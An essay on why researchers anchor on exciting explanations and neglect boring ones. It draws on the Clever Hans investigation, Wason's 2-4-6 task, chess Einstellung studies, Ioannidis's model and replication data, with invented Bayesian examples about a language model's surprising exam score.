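# Anchoring on an exciting explanation in research: why simple, boring hypotheses are neglected and how to get them tested

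## What it means to anchor on an exciting explanation

Researchers anchor on an exciting explanation when they see something striking, think of a striking reason for it, and gather evidence that fits that reason without testing a duller one that fits just as well. The exciting explanation may be true, but the evidence would have looked much the same if it were false. Doctors, psychologists, and researchers who study animal behaviour or neural networks have all described versions of this mistake. Some attribute it to individual habits of reasoning, and others to what journals reward or to research tools that return an explanation for almost anything. There is also a case for giving bold ideas some protection from early dismissal.

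### Clever Hans

In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, was showing his horse Hans to visitors in a Berlin courtyard. Hans answered questions by tapping a forefoot or moving his head. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) lists his feats. Asked for two fifths plus a half, Hans tapped nine, then ten. He gave the factors of 28, spelled out words, told the time to the minute and picked out the note that spoiled a chord. Experienced educators judged him to be at about the level of a 13- or 14-year-old child. Fraud was hard to believe because von Osten took no fee and the horse also answered strangers while his master was away. Several naturalists said they were convinced.

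Doubters proposed many rival explanations, including von Osten's slouch hat, his long coat, the hand he put in his carrot pocket, smell, body heat, and rays from the human brain. Hardly anyone tested the explanation they favoured. In September 1904 a group of thirteen men examined the horse, but only to find out whether anyone was signalling to him on purpose. They found no tricks, and many people took this to mean that Hans could think.

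The main boring alternative was that Hans was reacting to something the questioner did unknowingly. Carl Stumpf, a Berlin psychologist, began a proper investigation that October, with Pfungst running the experiments. If Hans worked out his own answers, he should do equally well whether or not the questioner knew them, but if he was reading them off the questioner, he should do much worse when the questioner didn't know them.

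Pfungst showed Hans cards with numerals on them, held so that nobody present could see the number, and alternated these trials with ones in which the questioner knew it. Hans got 8% of 49 trials right when the questioner didn't know the number and 98% of 42 when he did. To test sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the two men knew the total. Because the two kinds of trial alternated, tiredness could not explain the failures.

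Von Osten's side explained these failures by telling visitors that Hans could tell when a questioner was ignorant, lost respect for him and played games at his expense. This explanation predicts the same failures, so the card trials alone can't rule it out, but trials with blinders can. With large blinders on, Hans could hear a questioner who knew the answer but could not see him. He got 2 of 35 questions right, compared with 89% of 56 when the questioner was in view. If Hans lost respect only for ignorant questioners, he should have done well in both conditions.

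Pfungst eventually spotted the cue. After asking a question, people bent their heads slightly forward, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they gave a tiny upward jerk of the head, and he stopped. Pfungst could make Hans answer correctly or incorrectly by deliberately making or suppressing these movements.

Von Osten did test his theory that Hans could hear his inward speech. He ran 20 trials in which he tried to block the sound, for instance with lined ear-muffs, and Hans got 95% of them wrong. In 28 trials where he thought the sound could get through, Hans made no mistakes. But von Osten knew which result to expect each time, and he was unconsciously cueing Hans with his head movements, so the results fitted cueing as well as they fitted inward speech. When Pfungst repeated the trials, he got some correct answers with the sound supposedly blocked, which astonished von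 Osten.

### Three things that go by the name of anchoring

An *exciting explanation* is one that would be new and important if true, and that attracts people partly for that reason. A *boring explanation* uses only causes researchers already know are at work, such as the wording of a question, leaked data, a bug, chance or a misread instruction. A *discriminating test* is one where two rival explanations predict different results, as with Pfungst's hidden cards. In research, *anchoring* means letting the first hypothesis determine what people look for and what they count as evidence.

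Psychologists use "anchoring" more narrowly. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, defined it as the pull of a starting number on a later estimate. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the share of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number on the wheel, and then asked them to estimate the share. The median estimate was 25% in the group that got a 10 and 45% in the group that got a 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. The experiment is good evidence that arbitrary starting numbers influence numerical estimates. But the number was not an exciting idea, and the subjects were not defending a theory about it, so applying the result to a scientist with a favourite hypothesis is an analogy that needs separate evidence.

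Doctors use "anchoring" in a sense closer to the research case. The Merck Manuals' *Cognitive Errors in Clinical Decision Making* describes clinicians who stay attached to an initial impression even as contradictory data accumulate.

Attachment to one explanation is easy to confuse with never having thought of a rival. Relias Media's *EP "Anchoring" on a Diagnosis Can Result in Malpractice Claim* describes an emergency physician who saw a patient after a spell of weakness on one side of the body. He had picked up a history of head injury from somewhere, so he suspected concussion and ordered a scan of the head and neck. It showed no bleed or fracture, and he sent the patient home. The next day another hospital found a torn carotid artery and a stroke. The article blames anchoring, but it also mentions that stroke was never on the physician's list of possibilities. On that description, he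 ran sensible checks for the only explanation he had thought of, rather than resisting the right one.

Both failings turn up in the Hans affair, in different men. Von Osten was attached to his theory. When the blinder trials failed, he flew into a rage at the horse and seemed about to give the theory up, but the next day he believed in it as firmly as ever. More contrary evidence would have done little to change his mind. Stumpf was quite prepared to change his mind in either direction, but he admits in his introduction to Pfungst's book that he had not expected the cue to be a movement. He had been thinking of a faint nasal whisper. Being more open-minded would have done little to help him, because he was missing a hypothesis.

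### Boring is different from simple

People often defend boring explanations by appealing to simplicity. This is a mistake, or at least a risky shortcut, because the exciting explanation can be simpler and still be false. "Hans can think" is false, but it has only one part and covers the fractions, the calendar and the music at once. Pfungst's account requires a questioner whose posture shifts at the right tap, a horse unusually good at seeing small movements, and years of bread and carrots that taught the horse to respond to them.

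The British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan made much the same point ten years before the Hans investigation. His rule, now known as Morgan's canon, was that nobody should credit an animal with a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain what it did. Thomas (1998), in *Lloyd Morgan's Canon*, shows how later psychologists misread this as a rule in favour of simplicity. Morgan thought reason would often be the simpler explanation of clever behaviour, and he warned that the simplicity of an explanation "is no necessary criterion of its truth". One of his examples was the canyon of the Colorado, which a single earthquake would explain more simply than a river wearing away rock over long ages.

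Simplicity also depends on what one counts. According to the entry on Morgan's canon in the OECS, an encyclopedia of cognitive science, crediting chimpanzees with human-like causal learning adds a mental process to the explanation but may require fewer evolutionary changes, since chimpanzees are close relatives of humans. The entry suggests a more modest use of the canon, in which researchers who know that a species has some basic learning ability rule it out as the explanation before inferring a more sophisticated one. An explanation based on such a known ability is close to the definition of a boring explanation. It is worth checking early because its cause is already present, even if the explanation has many parts.

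"Already there" is a loose description, though. In 1904, physiologists knew that thoughts come with involuntary movements, and trainers knew that animals could follow signals, but nobody knew that a horse could see movements too small for a circus manager to notice. The September group believed that it had excluded unintended signals of the familiar kinds, and it may well have been right. The true explanation was closely related to the one the group had dismissed, which shows that ruling out one boring explanation doesn't rule out others like it.

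### How much a striking result should move anyone

To update beliefs with Bayes' rule, one multiplies the probability each explanation had before the observation by the probability of the observation if that explanation were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

In an invented example, a language model, which is a neural network trained to continue text, gets a surprisingly high score on a difficult exam. The exciting explanation is that it has a new reasoning ability. The boring explanation is that the exam questions had leaked into its training text. A third category has to cover every other explanation. A researcher then writes new questions that cannot have leaked, and the model scores well again.

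| Explanation | Before | Chance of the high score | After the high score | Chance of a high score on fresh questions | After the fresh questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New ability (exciting) | 5% | 0.9 | 12% | 0.9 | 56% |
| Leaked questions (boring) | 35% | 0.8 | 73% | 0.05 | 19% |
| Something else | 60% | 0.1 | 16% | 0.3 | 25% |

For the first score, the products are 0.045, 0.28 and 0.06, which add up to 0.385. Dividing each by that total gives the percentages, which add up to 101 because of rounding. The probability of the new ability has more than doubled, from 5% to 12%, and someone watching only that row would feel that things were going well, but the leak is still about six times as likely.

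Now suppose the researcher never thought of a leak. With only the other two rows, and the same numbers in them, the same score raises the probability of the new ability to about 43%. Most of that apparent support comes from leaving out the leak.

A high score on the fresh questions is 18 times more likely under a new ability than under a leak, so the exciting explanation becomes the more likely one, though at 56% it is hardly settled. Had the model done badly on them, the probability of a new ability would have fallen to about 1%. Another result like the first exam's would be only 1.125 times more likely under the exciting explanation (0.9 divided by 0.8), so it would take seventeen of them, all independent of one another, to make the two explanations equally likely. Von Osten had given far more than seventeen demonstrations, but repeat demonstrations are seldom independent.

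These numbers are made up, and researchers rarely have good ones. Neel Nanda's advice supports the 60% for "something else", which may look too generous. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, a series of posts from 2025, he advises giving most of the probability to "something I haven't thought of yet". Nanda works at Google DeepMind on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks. He also writes that one of his most common reasons for dismissing a paper is that he sees "a simple and boring explanation" which its authors didn't test. He guesses that at least half of all papers are close to useless for lack of scepticism. He is one researcher judging from his own reading, he didn't count papers, and he treats "simple" and "boring" as the same thing, as people usually do. Still, his judgement suggests that the problem is common in his field.

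### Some vocabulary from machine learning

A neural network turns one set of numbers into another through many layers of simple arithmetic. Its *weights* are the adjustable numbers that set how strongly each value affects the next. The programmer first sets them at random (*random initialisation*), so the output is noise before training. Training then adjusts the weights slightly, example by example, to improve the output. Nanda described the instruction to the interviewer Robert Wiblin as "be a bit more like this data point next time". Nobody designs the finished arrangement, so people have to study it afterwards, much as they would study an animal. *Activations* are the numbers the network computes between input and output. They change with every input, while the weights normally stay fixed after training.

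A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of a network's activations to predict a property of the input. A researcher might record a network's activations on a thousand sentences, half true and half false, and train a probe to tell the two groups apart. If the probe succeeds, the exciting explanation is that the network represents whether a sentence is true, while a boring one is that the false sentences happen to contain the word "not" more often.

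Three kinds of check help to tell such explanations apart, and Pfungst used a version of each:

- A *baseline* is the score of the simplest method that could do the job. For the probe, it might be a classifier that only counts words. Hans was prone to tap three whatever anyone asked him, so Pfungst gave him little credit for a correct three.
- A *null test* runs the same analysis where the claimed effect cannot exist, to see whether it shows up anyway. Researchers can train the same probe on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Pfungst found that Hans answered just as accurately when nobody had put the question to him in any form.
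- An *ablation* removes or disables one part of a system to see whether the result depends on it. In a network this can mean setting some of the activations to zero. With Hans it meant the blinders.

An ablation has to remove the part completely, and the first blinders did not completely block Hans's view of the questioner. They were too small and stuck out at an angle from the horse's head, and Hans kept straining to see round them. Of 108 trials, Pfungst could be sure in only 25 that Hans had not seen the questioner, and Hans got 24% of those right. In another 39, Pfungst could not tell, and Hans got 72% right. Von Osten counted these doubtful trials as unseen, which raises the "unseen" score to roughly half and makes it look as though Hans could answer without seeing the questioner.

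## The view that the fault lies in how people test hypotheses

On one view, researchers anchor because people are bad at testing their own ideas. They grow fond of an explanation, look for supporting evidence where they expect to find it, and stop once they find some. If this is right, even a careful person working alone, with no career at stake and no elaborate tools, would make the mistake.

### Affection for a theory

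The classic statement of this view is Chamberlin's *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* (1890). Chamberlin, a geologist, compared a researcher's feeling for a theory to a parent's feeling for a child. He thought the attachment began as soon as someone had an original explanation that seemed satisfactory. The researcher extends the explanation to similar cases and soon has a general theory based only on a first quick look. He still calls it tentative, but it is "lovingly tentative, and not impartially tentative". From then on he picks out the facts that fit and passes over those that don't, without noticing. Eventually the theory looks overwhelmingly established to him, and he uses it to decide what to investigate next.

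To cure this, Chamberlin recommended starting with every reasonable explanation one can think of, so that the researcher becomes the parent of a family of hypotheses and has less reason to pick a favourite. He didn't think self-restraint would be enough. Reformers had already told scientists to collect facts and leave theories alone, which he thought took the life out of research. He thought using a single "working hypothesis" to guide what to look at was better, but that it easily turns into a ruling theory.

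His example was the basins of the North American Great Lakes. Some geologists said the basins were old river valleys with blocked outlets, some said glaciers had dug them out, and others said the earth's crust had sagged. Chamberlin thought there was good evidence for all three explanations but that none was enough alone, so the problem was to work out how much each cause had contributed. A geologist who considered only one cause would have found plenty of genuine evidence for it, but would have overestimated how much it contributed. A researcher could make the same mistake about a language model's high exam score if it came partly from leaked questions and partly from a new ability.

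Platt (1964), in *Strong Inference*, turned the idea into a procedure. Platt was a biophysicist at Chicago who wanted to know why molecular biology and high-energy physics were moving so much faster than other fields. He thought the main reason was that people in them regularly went through these steps:

1. Think of alternative hypotheses.
2. Devise a crucial experiment whose possible results would each rule out one or more of them.
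3. Carry it out so as to get a clean result.
4. Repeat with whatever is left, splitting it into finer hypotheses.

The best example in John Platt's "Strong Inference" is the blackboards of Francis Crick and Sydney Brenner in Cambridge. The latest result went on the top line. Below it went two or three possible explanations, or a little list of "What he did wrong", so the boring explanations were on the board the same day as the exciting result. Below those were experiments that could narrow down the possibilities.

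Platt credits Chamberlin with finding both the cause of the problem and its solution, but their aims differed somewhat. Platt wanted hypotheses that exclude one another, so that each experiment eliminates at least one. That method doesn't suit the lake basins, because none of the three hypotheses should have been eliminated.

Neither Chamberlin nor Platt offers much evidence for the diagnosis. Chamberlin describes what he has noticed about how minds work and appeals to his audience's experience. Platt picked fields that were doing well and found his method in them. He mentions other possible reasons for their success, such as easier problems, better people and bigger research contracts, and calls them "important but inadequate". But he doesn't look for fields that used strong inference and progressed slowly, or fields that progressed quickly without it, though his own method seems to require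 this.

### Testing only where the idea should work

Psychologists have looked for this fault in experiments. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students, one at a time, that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. The students tried to discover the rule by writing down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and after each set he told them whether it fitted. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

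Six students announced the right rule on their first try. Another 22 announced a wrong rule first, most often that the numbers went up in twos, and one never announced anything. The students who were wrong had tried 3.7 sets of numbers on average before announcing, compared with eight for those who were right. Wason had said "no" to an average of 4% of the sets from students who were wrong, compared with 21% for those who were right. More than half the time, a student who had just heard that a rule was wrong next tried a set that still fitted it. Three students announced the same rule again in different words, and Wason compared them to people who blame a failed spell on a slip in the wording.

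One 19-year-old tried 8, 10, 12, then 14, 16, 18, then 20, 22, 24, then 1, 3, 5. All fitted the rule, and she announced that each number was two more than the last. Told that this was wrong, she tried 2, 6, 10 and 1, 50, 99, and announced that the middle number was the average of the other two. Her next two announcements were also about equal gaps. She then tried 1, 4, 9, her first rising sequence with unequal gaps, and got the rule 17 minutes after she started.

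The obvious moral is that people should try to refute their ideas instead of confirming them. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that this confuses what a person hopes to find with where that person looks. They used the term *positive test* for trying a case where the hypothesis predicts a "yes", whatever the person is hoping for. A positive test can refute a hypothesis perfectly well if the answer comes back "no". The trouble with Wason's task is that, for someone who believes "up in twos", that can't happen:

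| Set tried | Does it go up in twos? | Answer | What happens to "up in twos" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 10, 12 | Yes | Yes | Survives |
| 12, 8, 4 | No | No | Survives |
| 1, 4, 9 | No | Yes | Refuted |

Every set that goes up in twos is also in increasing order, so no number of sets like 8, 10, 12 would expose the mistake. Only an increasing set with other gaps can expose it. A set like 12, 8, 4 doesn't go up in twos, but it wouldn't help either, because the hypothesis predicts a "no" and the answer is "no".

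Suppose people may use only whole numbers from 1 to 20. There are 8,000 possible sets of three, counting different orders separately and allowing repeats. Of these, 1,140 are in increasing order, and 16 of those go up in twos. None of the 16 can expose the mistake, but 1,124 of the other 7,984 sets can, so a set picked at random from those 7,984 has about a one in seven chance of exposing it.

If the two rules are swapped, so that the student believes "increasing order" and the true rule is "up in twos", the positive test 1, 4, 9 gets a "no" and exposes the error. Sets outside the hypothesis, such as 12, 8, 4, can't expose it, because every set that goes up in twos is also in increasing order. So only positive tests can show that a hypothesis is too broad, though they can't show that it is too narrow.

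Many real hypotheses include some cases they shouldn't and miss others they should include. Klayman and Ha showed that for these hypotheses, positive tests are often more likely to expose an error than tests of other cases. Suppose 10% of cases have some property, and the hypothesis also picks out 10% of cases but wrongly includes 2% of all cases. It must then also miss 2%. A positive test exposes an error with probability 2/10, or 20%, while a test outside the hypothesis does so with probability 2/90, or about 2%. More generally, if the property and the hypothesis each cover a share *p* of cases and the hypothesis wrongly includes a share *e*, the two probabilities are *e*/*p* and *e*/(1 − *p*). Positive tests do better whenever *p* is below one half, as it is for any uncommon property.

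This is a good defence of ordinary practice, but the calculation assumes that people choose their positive tests fairly from everything the hypothesis covers. Von Osten's demonstrations with Clever Hans were positive tests, but he usually knew the answers to his own questions. In those cases thinking and cueing predict the same result, so he wouldn't have found a failure however sincerely he looked for one.

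Wason thought a wrong rule was easy to escape, because people can test a rule without having a rival one. A student only has to write down a set of numbers that resembles the earlier ones but breaks the suspected rule. This works well with numbers, but in research a new case could differ from the old ones in endless ways, and researchers often need a rival explanation to know which difference to try. For example, Pfungst hid the cards from the questioner because he suspected that the questioner was influencing the answers.

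Wason also considers a more charitable explanation, that the students may have assumed only one rule could fit 2, 4, 6, as in the number puzzles in intelligence tests. Of the 13 students who announced exactly one wrong rule, ten got it right on their next attempt. Most of them could therefore think of other rules once they knew they needed to, but researchers usually have no one to tell them that their first explanation is wrong.

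### Looking in the same place

Wason's students chose the wrong cases to try. *Why good thoughts block better ones* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports a more worrying problem in strong chess players, who believed they were looking for alternatives when mostly they weren't. The players were asked to find the shortest win in a position that had two. One was a well-known five-move sequence called a smothered mate, and the other was less familiar but took only three moves. Everyone soon spotted the smothered mate and then said they were looking for something shorter, but an eye-tracker showed that they were still looking mostly at the squares and pieces involved in the smothered mate.

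None of them found the shorter win. A second group of similar strength saw the same position with one piece moved, so that the smothered mate no longer worked, and all of them found the shorter win.

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, measured this effect in players of different strengths. (*Einstellung* is German for a mental set.) With both wins available, 50% of International Masters found the shorter one, as did 18% of Masters and none of the Candidate Masters, the rank below. With the smothered mate removed, all the players in these three groups found it. Players about three standard deviations weaker than the International Masters had a 63% success rate without the smothered mate. The familiar idea therefore reduced International Masters to roughly the level of players who would almost never beat them.

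The distraction also continued after the smothered mate was no longer possible. Experts who had first seen the two-win position then took 78 seconds to find the shorter win, compared with 37 seconds for experts who had not seen that position.

The players in these experiments anchored on the smothered mate even though they were looking for a different solution, so anchoring doesn't require the affection that Chamberlin thought people feel for their theories. A researcher who honestly reports having looked for other explanations may therefore not have looked very far.

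The effect has a limit, though. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, gave 17 experts and 17 novices four positions, each containing a tempting, familiar-looking move. In one position the move was good but not the best, and eight players in each group chose it. These players kept looking at the part of the board involved in that move, whereas the nine experts who found a better move gradually looked away. In the other three positions the familiar move was a blunder. None of the experts chose it, and neither did most of the novices. The comparison is somewhat weak because only one position had a good familiar move, and it always came before the other three. Still, it suggests that people can let go of a first idea when they can see that it fails.

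An exciting explanation that fits all the results so far is more like the good familiar move than the blunder, because nothing is visibly wrong with it. The chess players found it hardest to look for other moves in that situation.

The chess results help explain why people stick with their first idea, but not why that idea would be an exciting one. The chess players got stuck on the *familiar* solution. Researchers who behaved the same way would get stuck on bugs and leaked data, which they have seen many times before, and would neglect new ideas.

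### The gorilla in the data

The biologists Yanai and Lercher (2020) ran a more direct experiment on data analysis in *A hypothesis is a liability*. They gave students invented data on the body mass index and one day's step count of 1,786 people. One group had to test three hypotheses, such as whether men and women differed in their average number of steps, and say whether they could conclude anything else. The other group was asked only what they concluded. Plotting steps against body mass index revealed a picture of a gorilla waving.

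Students without a hypothesis found the gorilla more often, with an odds ratio of 4.8 (P = 0.034, 33 students). Yanai and Lercher describe this as almost five times more likely, which is misleading because odds aren't probabilities. If, for example, 25% of the students with a hypothesis had found the gorilla, an odds ratio of 4.8 would mean that about 62% of the others had, or about two and a half times the rate. With only 33 students, the true effect could also be much smaller or larger than the measured one.

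Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021), in *The data-hypothesis relationship*, objected that the gorilla had nothing to do with health, so missing it was no worse than a meteorologist missing a gorilla-shaped cloud. They compared the experiment to a magician's misdirection, because the experimenters hid something, gave people a distracting task, and then revealed what they had missed. They also argued that nobody can explore data without some expectation about what might matter, so even the "hypothesis-free" students had hypotheses of a kind.

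Yanai and Lercher replied in *The data-hypothesis conversation* that they had wanted to find out whether hypotheses distract people. The gorilla served only to show whether students had plotted the data, which is a sensible first step with any dataset. By "hypothesis" they meant an idea that someone sets out to test, and they thought their critics had used the word so broadly that it covered any conscious thought. The critics, Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021), responded in *Data bias* that data becomes meaningful only in response to human questions and theories.

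The reply seems right about the misdirection, and the argument over the word doesn't affect the result. But neither side says much about a boring explanation for the gorilla result. The students with hypotheses may just have been busy with their three extra tasks, all of which they could do without drawing a plot. A third group with three extra tasks that involved no hypothesis, such as working out three averages, would help to tell these explanations apart.

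The gorilla was an extra finding, not a rival explanation of anything. Even if hypotheses caused students to miss it, that is different from believing something false because they had overlooked the truth.

In a later experiment, reported in *Novel predictions arise from contradictions*, Yanai and Lercher (2021) asked 171 computer science students whether they expected richer people to be happier or less happy, then showed them a plot of invented data. Richer people in the plot were less happy overall but happier within each age group. When asked whether the data suggested that wealth leads to happiness, 35% of the students who had expected richer people to be happier said yes (42 of 119), compared with 13% of those who had expected them to be less happy (7 of 52).

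So people looking at the same plot tended to see what they had expected. The students came with their own expectations, though, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Also, 77 of the 119 didn't report the link they had expected, which suggests that expectation influenced what people saw but didn't determine it.

### Why excitement might matter

A smothered mate and a rule about increasing numbers are not exciting discoveries, so these examples alone don't make the case against exciting explanations in particular. In *Inference to the Best Explanation* (1991), the philosopher Peter Lipton distinguishes the *loveliest* explanation, which would give the most understanding if it were true, from the *likeliest*, which is most probably true. It is very likely that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power", but this explains almost nothing. A conspiracy theory that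 ties dozens of odd events to one plot would explain them very well if it were true, but it is unlikely.

Researchers could then anchor on an exciting explanation because they look for the likeliest one but choose the one that would give them the most understanding if it were true. A bug in a scoring program would add nothing to their understanding of how minds or machines work, even when it is the most likely explanation given the evidence.

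Lipton himself argued that people use an explanation's loveliness as a guide to how likely it is, and that this can be reasonable. His distinction shows how an explanation could have one quality without the other, but it isn't evidence that researchers often confuse the two. Exciting explanations also aren't always lovely in his sense, since a result can be new and important without explaining much.

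In *Simplicity and Probability in Causal Explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) asked people to explain the symptoms of imaginary aliens. Each alien had two symptoms, which could come from one disease or from two separate diseases. When nothing else separated the explanations, people preferred the single disease. When two diseases were more probable, people needed disproportionately strong evidence before they chose that explanation. Some of those who stuck with an unlikely single disease later overestimated how common it was.

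To use invented numbers, suppose the single disease affects one alien in 1,000, while each of the other two affects one in 20 and they occur independently. Then one alien in 400 has both, which makes the pair two and a half times as likely as the single disease. Someone who just counts causes will choose the single disease, the less likely explanation. Lombrozo also found that people could overcome this preference when the information about probabilities was unambiguous, but researchers seldom have information that clear.

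This complicates the complaint that researchers neglect simple explanations, because people seem to like simplicity too much if it means having few causes. Chamberlin had noticed something similar in his students, who would rather hear that glaciers scooped out the Great Lakes than work out how much each of three causes had contributed. A preference for few causes would favour exciting explanations like "Hans can think" over boring ones with more causes. However, Lombrozo's participants had no theories or reputations of their own to defend.

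### What scientists do with results they don't like

Most of these experiments used short puzzles, and most of the participants weren't scientists. To see how scientists reason at work, the psychologist Kevin Dunbar spent a year following four molecular biology laboratories and sitting in on their meetings. He described what he saw in *How Scientists Really Reason* (1995) and later papers. Unexpected results were common. The scientists didn't ignore them, but they often blamed the method first, suspecting a contaminated sample or the wrong conditions, for example. If the result persisted after they adjusted the method, they began to look for a new explanation. Colleagues at the meetings also suggested alternatives that the presenter had missed.

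This counts against the cruder versions of the view. A contaminated sample is a boring explanation, and these biologists quickly thought of explanations like it and tested them. They clearly had the skill that Wason's students seemed to lack, and they had colleagues to make up for blind spots like those of the chess players.

But it is also roughly what Chamberlin would have predicted. When an unexpected result contradicts a theory, blaming the method protects the theory. A contaminated sample can just as easily produce a result that agrees with the theory, and then nobody has an obvious reason to check for contamination.

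Blaming the method first can be reasonable. Yanai and Lercher point out that when an experiment seems to contradict the conservation of energy, scientists rightly look for a flaw in the experiment. The bias comes from checking unwelcome results harder than welcome ones. In Yanai and Lercher's description of how this happens in ordinary research, the first results disappoint, so the researchers look for problems and may find several real ones. As they fix them, the results may move towards the prediction. Once the expected pattern appears, the researchers are satisfied and stop checking.

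Checking only unwelcome results can mislead researchers even if they never discard a sound one. Suppose a laboratory runs 100 experiments on a question where the evidence is evenly balanced. Forty sound experiments favour its theory, forty sound ones go against it, and another ten on each side are faulty. The researchers check only the unwelcome results and correctly discard the ten faulty ones. They now have 50 results for the theory and 40 against, because they never checked for faults in the results they liked.

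So researchers seem less likely to neglect boring explanations when a result is unwelcome. Experiments outside the laboratory also suggest this. Bilalić and colleagues cite work from 1979 in which people accepted weaker evidence for views they already held than for views they rejected. But Dunbar observed responses to *unexpected* results, which can also be very welcome, so his observations don't settle how researchers treat a surprising finding they want to be true. A better test would give researchers the same flawed result and vary only whether they wanted it to be right.

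If researchers can think of boring explanations whenever they dislike a result, much of the problem lies in what makes them like a result. They like results that support their own theories, but even researchers with no theory to protect like results that will get published.

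## The view that the fault lies in what gets rewarded and published

Even if every researcher tested ideas fairly, dropped the ones that failed and had no favourite theory, exciting explanations with untested boring rivals could still fill the journals. This is because editors, readers and hiring committees choose which results to pay attention to. If they favour striking claims, and most striking claims are false, they will pick many false ones.

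### What gets noticed

In *That's Interesting!* (1971), the sociologist Murray Davis asked why some social theories become famous. He thought truth had very little to do with it, since people can still find a refuted theory interesting. He examined many well-known theories and found he could put them all in the form "what seems to be X is in reality non-X". Durkheim, for example, claimed that suicide, which looks like the act of an individual, is more importantly a product of society.

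Davis also described three kinds of dull claim. People respond "That's obvious!" to a claim that confirms what they already assume, "That's irrelevant!" to one that has no bearing on their assumptions, and "That's absurd!" to one that contradicts all of them. An interesting claim contradicts only one of their assumptions.

On this view, boring explanations start at a disadvantage because they use only causes that people already know. "The exam questions had leaked" is an obvious explanation for a language model's high score, unless the audience already believes the model has a new ability.

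The account is plausible, but Davis offers little evidence for it. He picked theories that were already in wide circulation and didn't look for ones that denied an assumption but were forgotten. His scheme is also so broad that few claims would fall outside it. A theory can count as interesting because it finds order in apparent disorder or disorder in apparent order, and he lists eleven more such pairs.

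There is also a good reason to favour surprising findings. According to *The importance of surprising findings in psychology* (2013), experiments can't do much to raise the probability of a theory that people already think is true, such as the "theory" that the six o'clock news tends to start at about six. But the low starting probability that makes a surprising claim worth testing also makes it likely to be false.

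### Few exciting hypotheses are true

In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Ioannidis (2005) worked out how the share of positive results that are true depends on what fraction of the tested hypotheses are true, how often studies detect a true one, and how often they support a false one.

In an invented example, researchers test 100 exciting hypotheses, of which 10 are true. Their studies detect 80% of the true ones. They also wrongly support 20% of the false ones, because a boring cause produced the expected result and nobody tested for it. The researchers then add a control for the boring cause, which removes 80% of the false positives but also 5% of the true positives.

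| | True hypotheses | False hypotheses | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Positive without the control | 8 | 18 | 31% |
| Positive with the control | 7.6 | 3.6 | 68% |

Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, recommends a quicker form of Bayes' rule for this calculation, which multiplies the odds before the study by the detection rate divided by the rate of false support. The odds start at 1 to 9. Without the control, the multiplier is 80/20, or 4, so the odds become 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. With the control, it is 76/4, or 19, so the odds become 19 to 9, a probability of 68%.

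If the same researchers had used the same tests, without the control, on 100 duller hypotheses of which half were true, they would have had 40 true positives and 10 false ones. So 80% of their positive results would have been true, compared with 31% for the exciting hypotheses, even though they reasoned equally well in both cases.

Nobody knows what share of exciting hypotheses are true. For psychology as a whole, *Estimating statistical power, posterior probability and publication bias of psychological research* suggests a plausible range of 5% to 20%, so 10% isn't an outlandish guess.

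The example also shows how good practice might hurt a career. The control cuts the number of positive results from 26 to about 11, so a laboratory that runs it has fewer than half as many exciting findings to publish. If jobs and grants go to people with exciting findings, laboratories that never thought of the control will do better, even if nobody in them meant to skip a check.

Selection can mislead people even when no boring cause has gone untested. Suppose chance is the only source of error and produces a positive result for 5% of false hypotheses, the conventional limit. One team testing the 100 hypotheses would get 8 true positives and 4.5 false ones, so 64% would be true. Now suppose ten teams independently test all 100. Each false hypothesis has a 40% chance of getting a positive result from at least one team, so about 36 of them will get one, and so will nearly all of the 10 true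 hypotheses. If people hear only about positive results, they will hear about 46 hypotheses, of which 22% are true.

Every team in this example did honest, competent work. Anyone who could see all the results could easily tell the true hypotheses from the false ones, because a true hypothesis would get about eight positive results out of ten and a false one would usually get none or one. Ioannidis concludes that findings are less reliable in "hot" fields, where many teams compete and each hurries to publish its most impressive positive result.

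His title claims more than this, and it drew objections. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a critique with the same main title, agreed that there were more false claims than many people suspected, but thought the proof was partly circular because the model allows even the best studies to provide only modest evidence. Ioannidis (2007) answered that his estimates of reliability ran from 0.1% to 85% depending on the type of study, and that even without bias most research that isn't large and randomised would probably stay below 50%. Wren (2005), in *Truth, Probability, and Frameworks*, objected that nobody can know the starting probabilities.

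These objections seriously challenge the word "most". The example above has the same weakness, since its result depends heavily on the assumed 20%. But the objections don't affect the comparison between exciting and dull hypotheses. If two groups of hypotheses are tested equally well, the group with a smaller share of true hypotheses will also have a smaller share of true findings among its positive results.

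### Whether surprising findings replicate less often

If this view is right, surprising findings should replicate less often than others. In 2015 a large group of psychologists published replications of 100 studies from three journals. Of the original studies, 97 had reported positive results. If all those effects had been real and accurately measured, about 89 of the replications should have succeeded, but only 35 did. The average effect shrank by half, from a correlation of 0.40 to 0.20.

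The psychologists also had ratings of how surprising each original result was. More surprising results replicated less often, but the correlation was weak (−0.24), accounting for roughly 6% of the variation in which studies replicated. The size of the original effect and the strength of the original statistical evidence predicted replication somewhat better. Half of the effects from cognitive psychology replicated, compared with a quarter of those from social psychology. If results in social psychology also tend to be more surprising, some of the correlation with surprise may come from other differences between the two fields.

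Dougherty and Horne (2022) reanalysed these data in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*. Surprising results again did worse, with a coefficient of −0.663 and a 95% credible interval from −1.225 to −0.121. But the Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect, was inconclusive.

Later replication projects haven't added much on surprise in particular:

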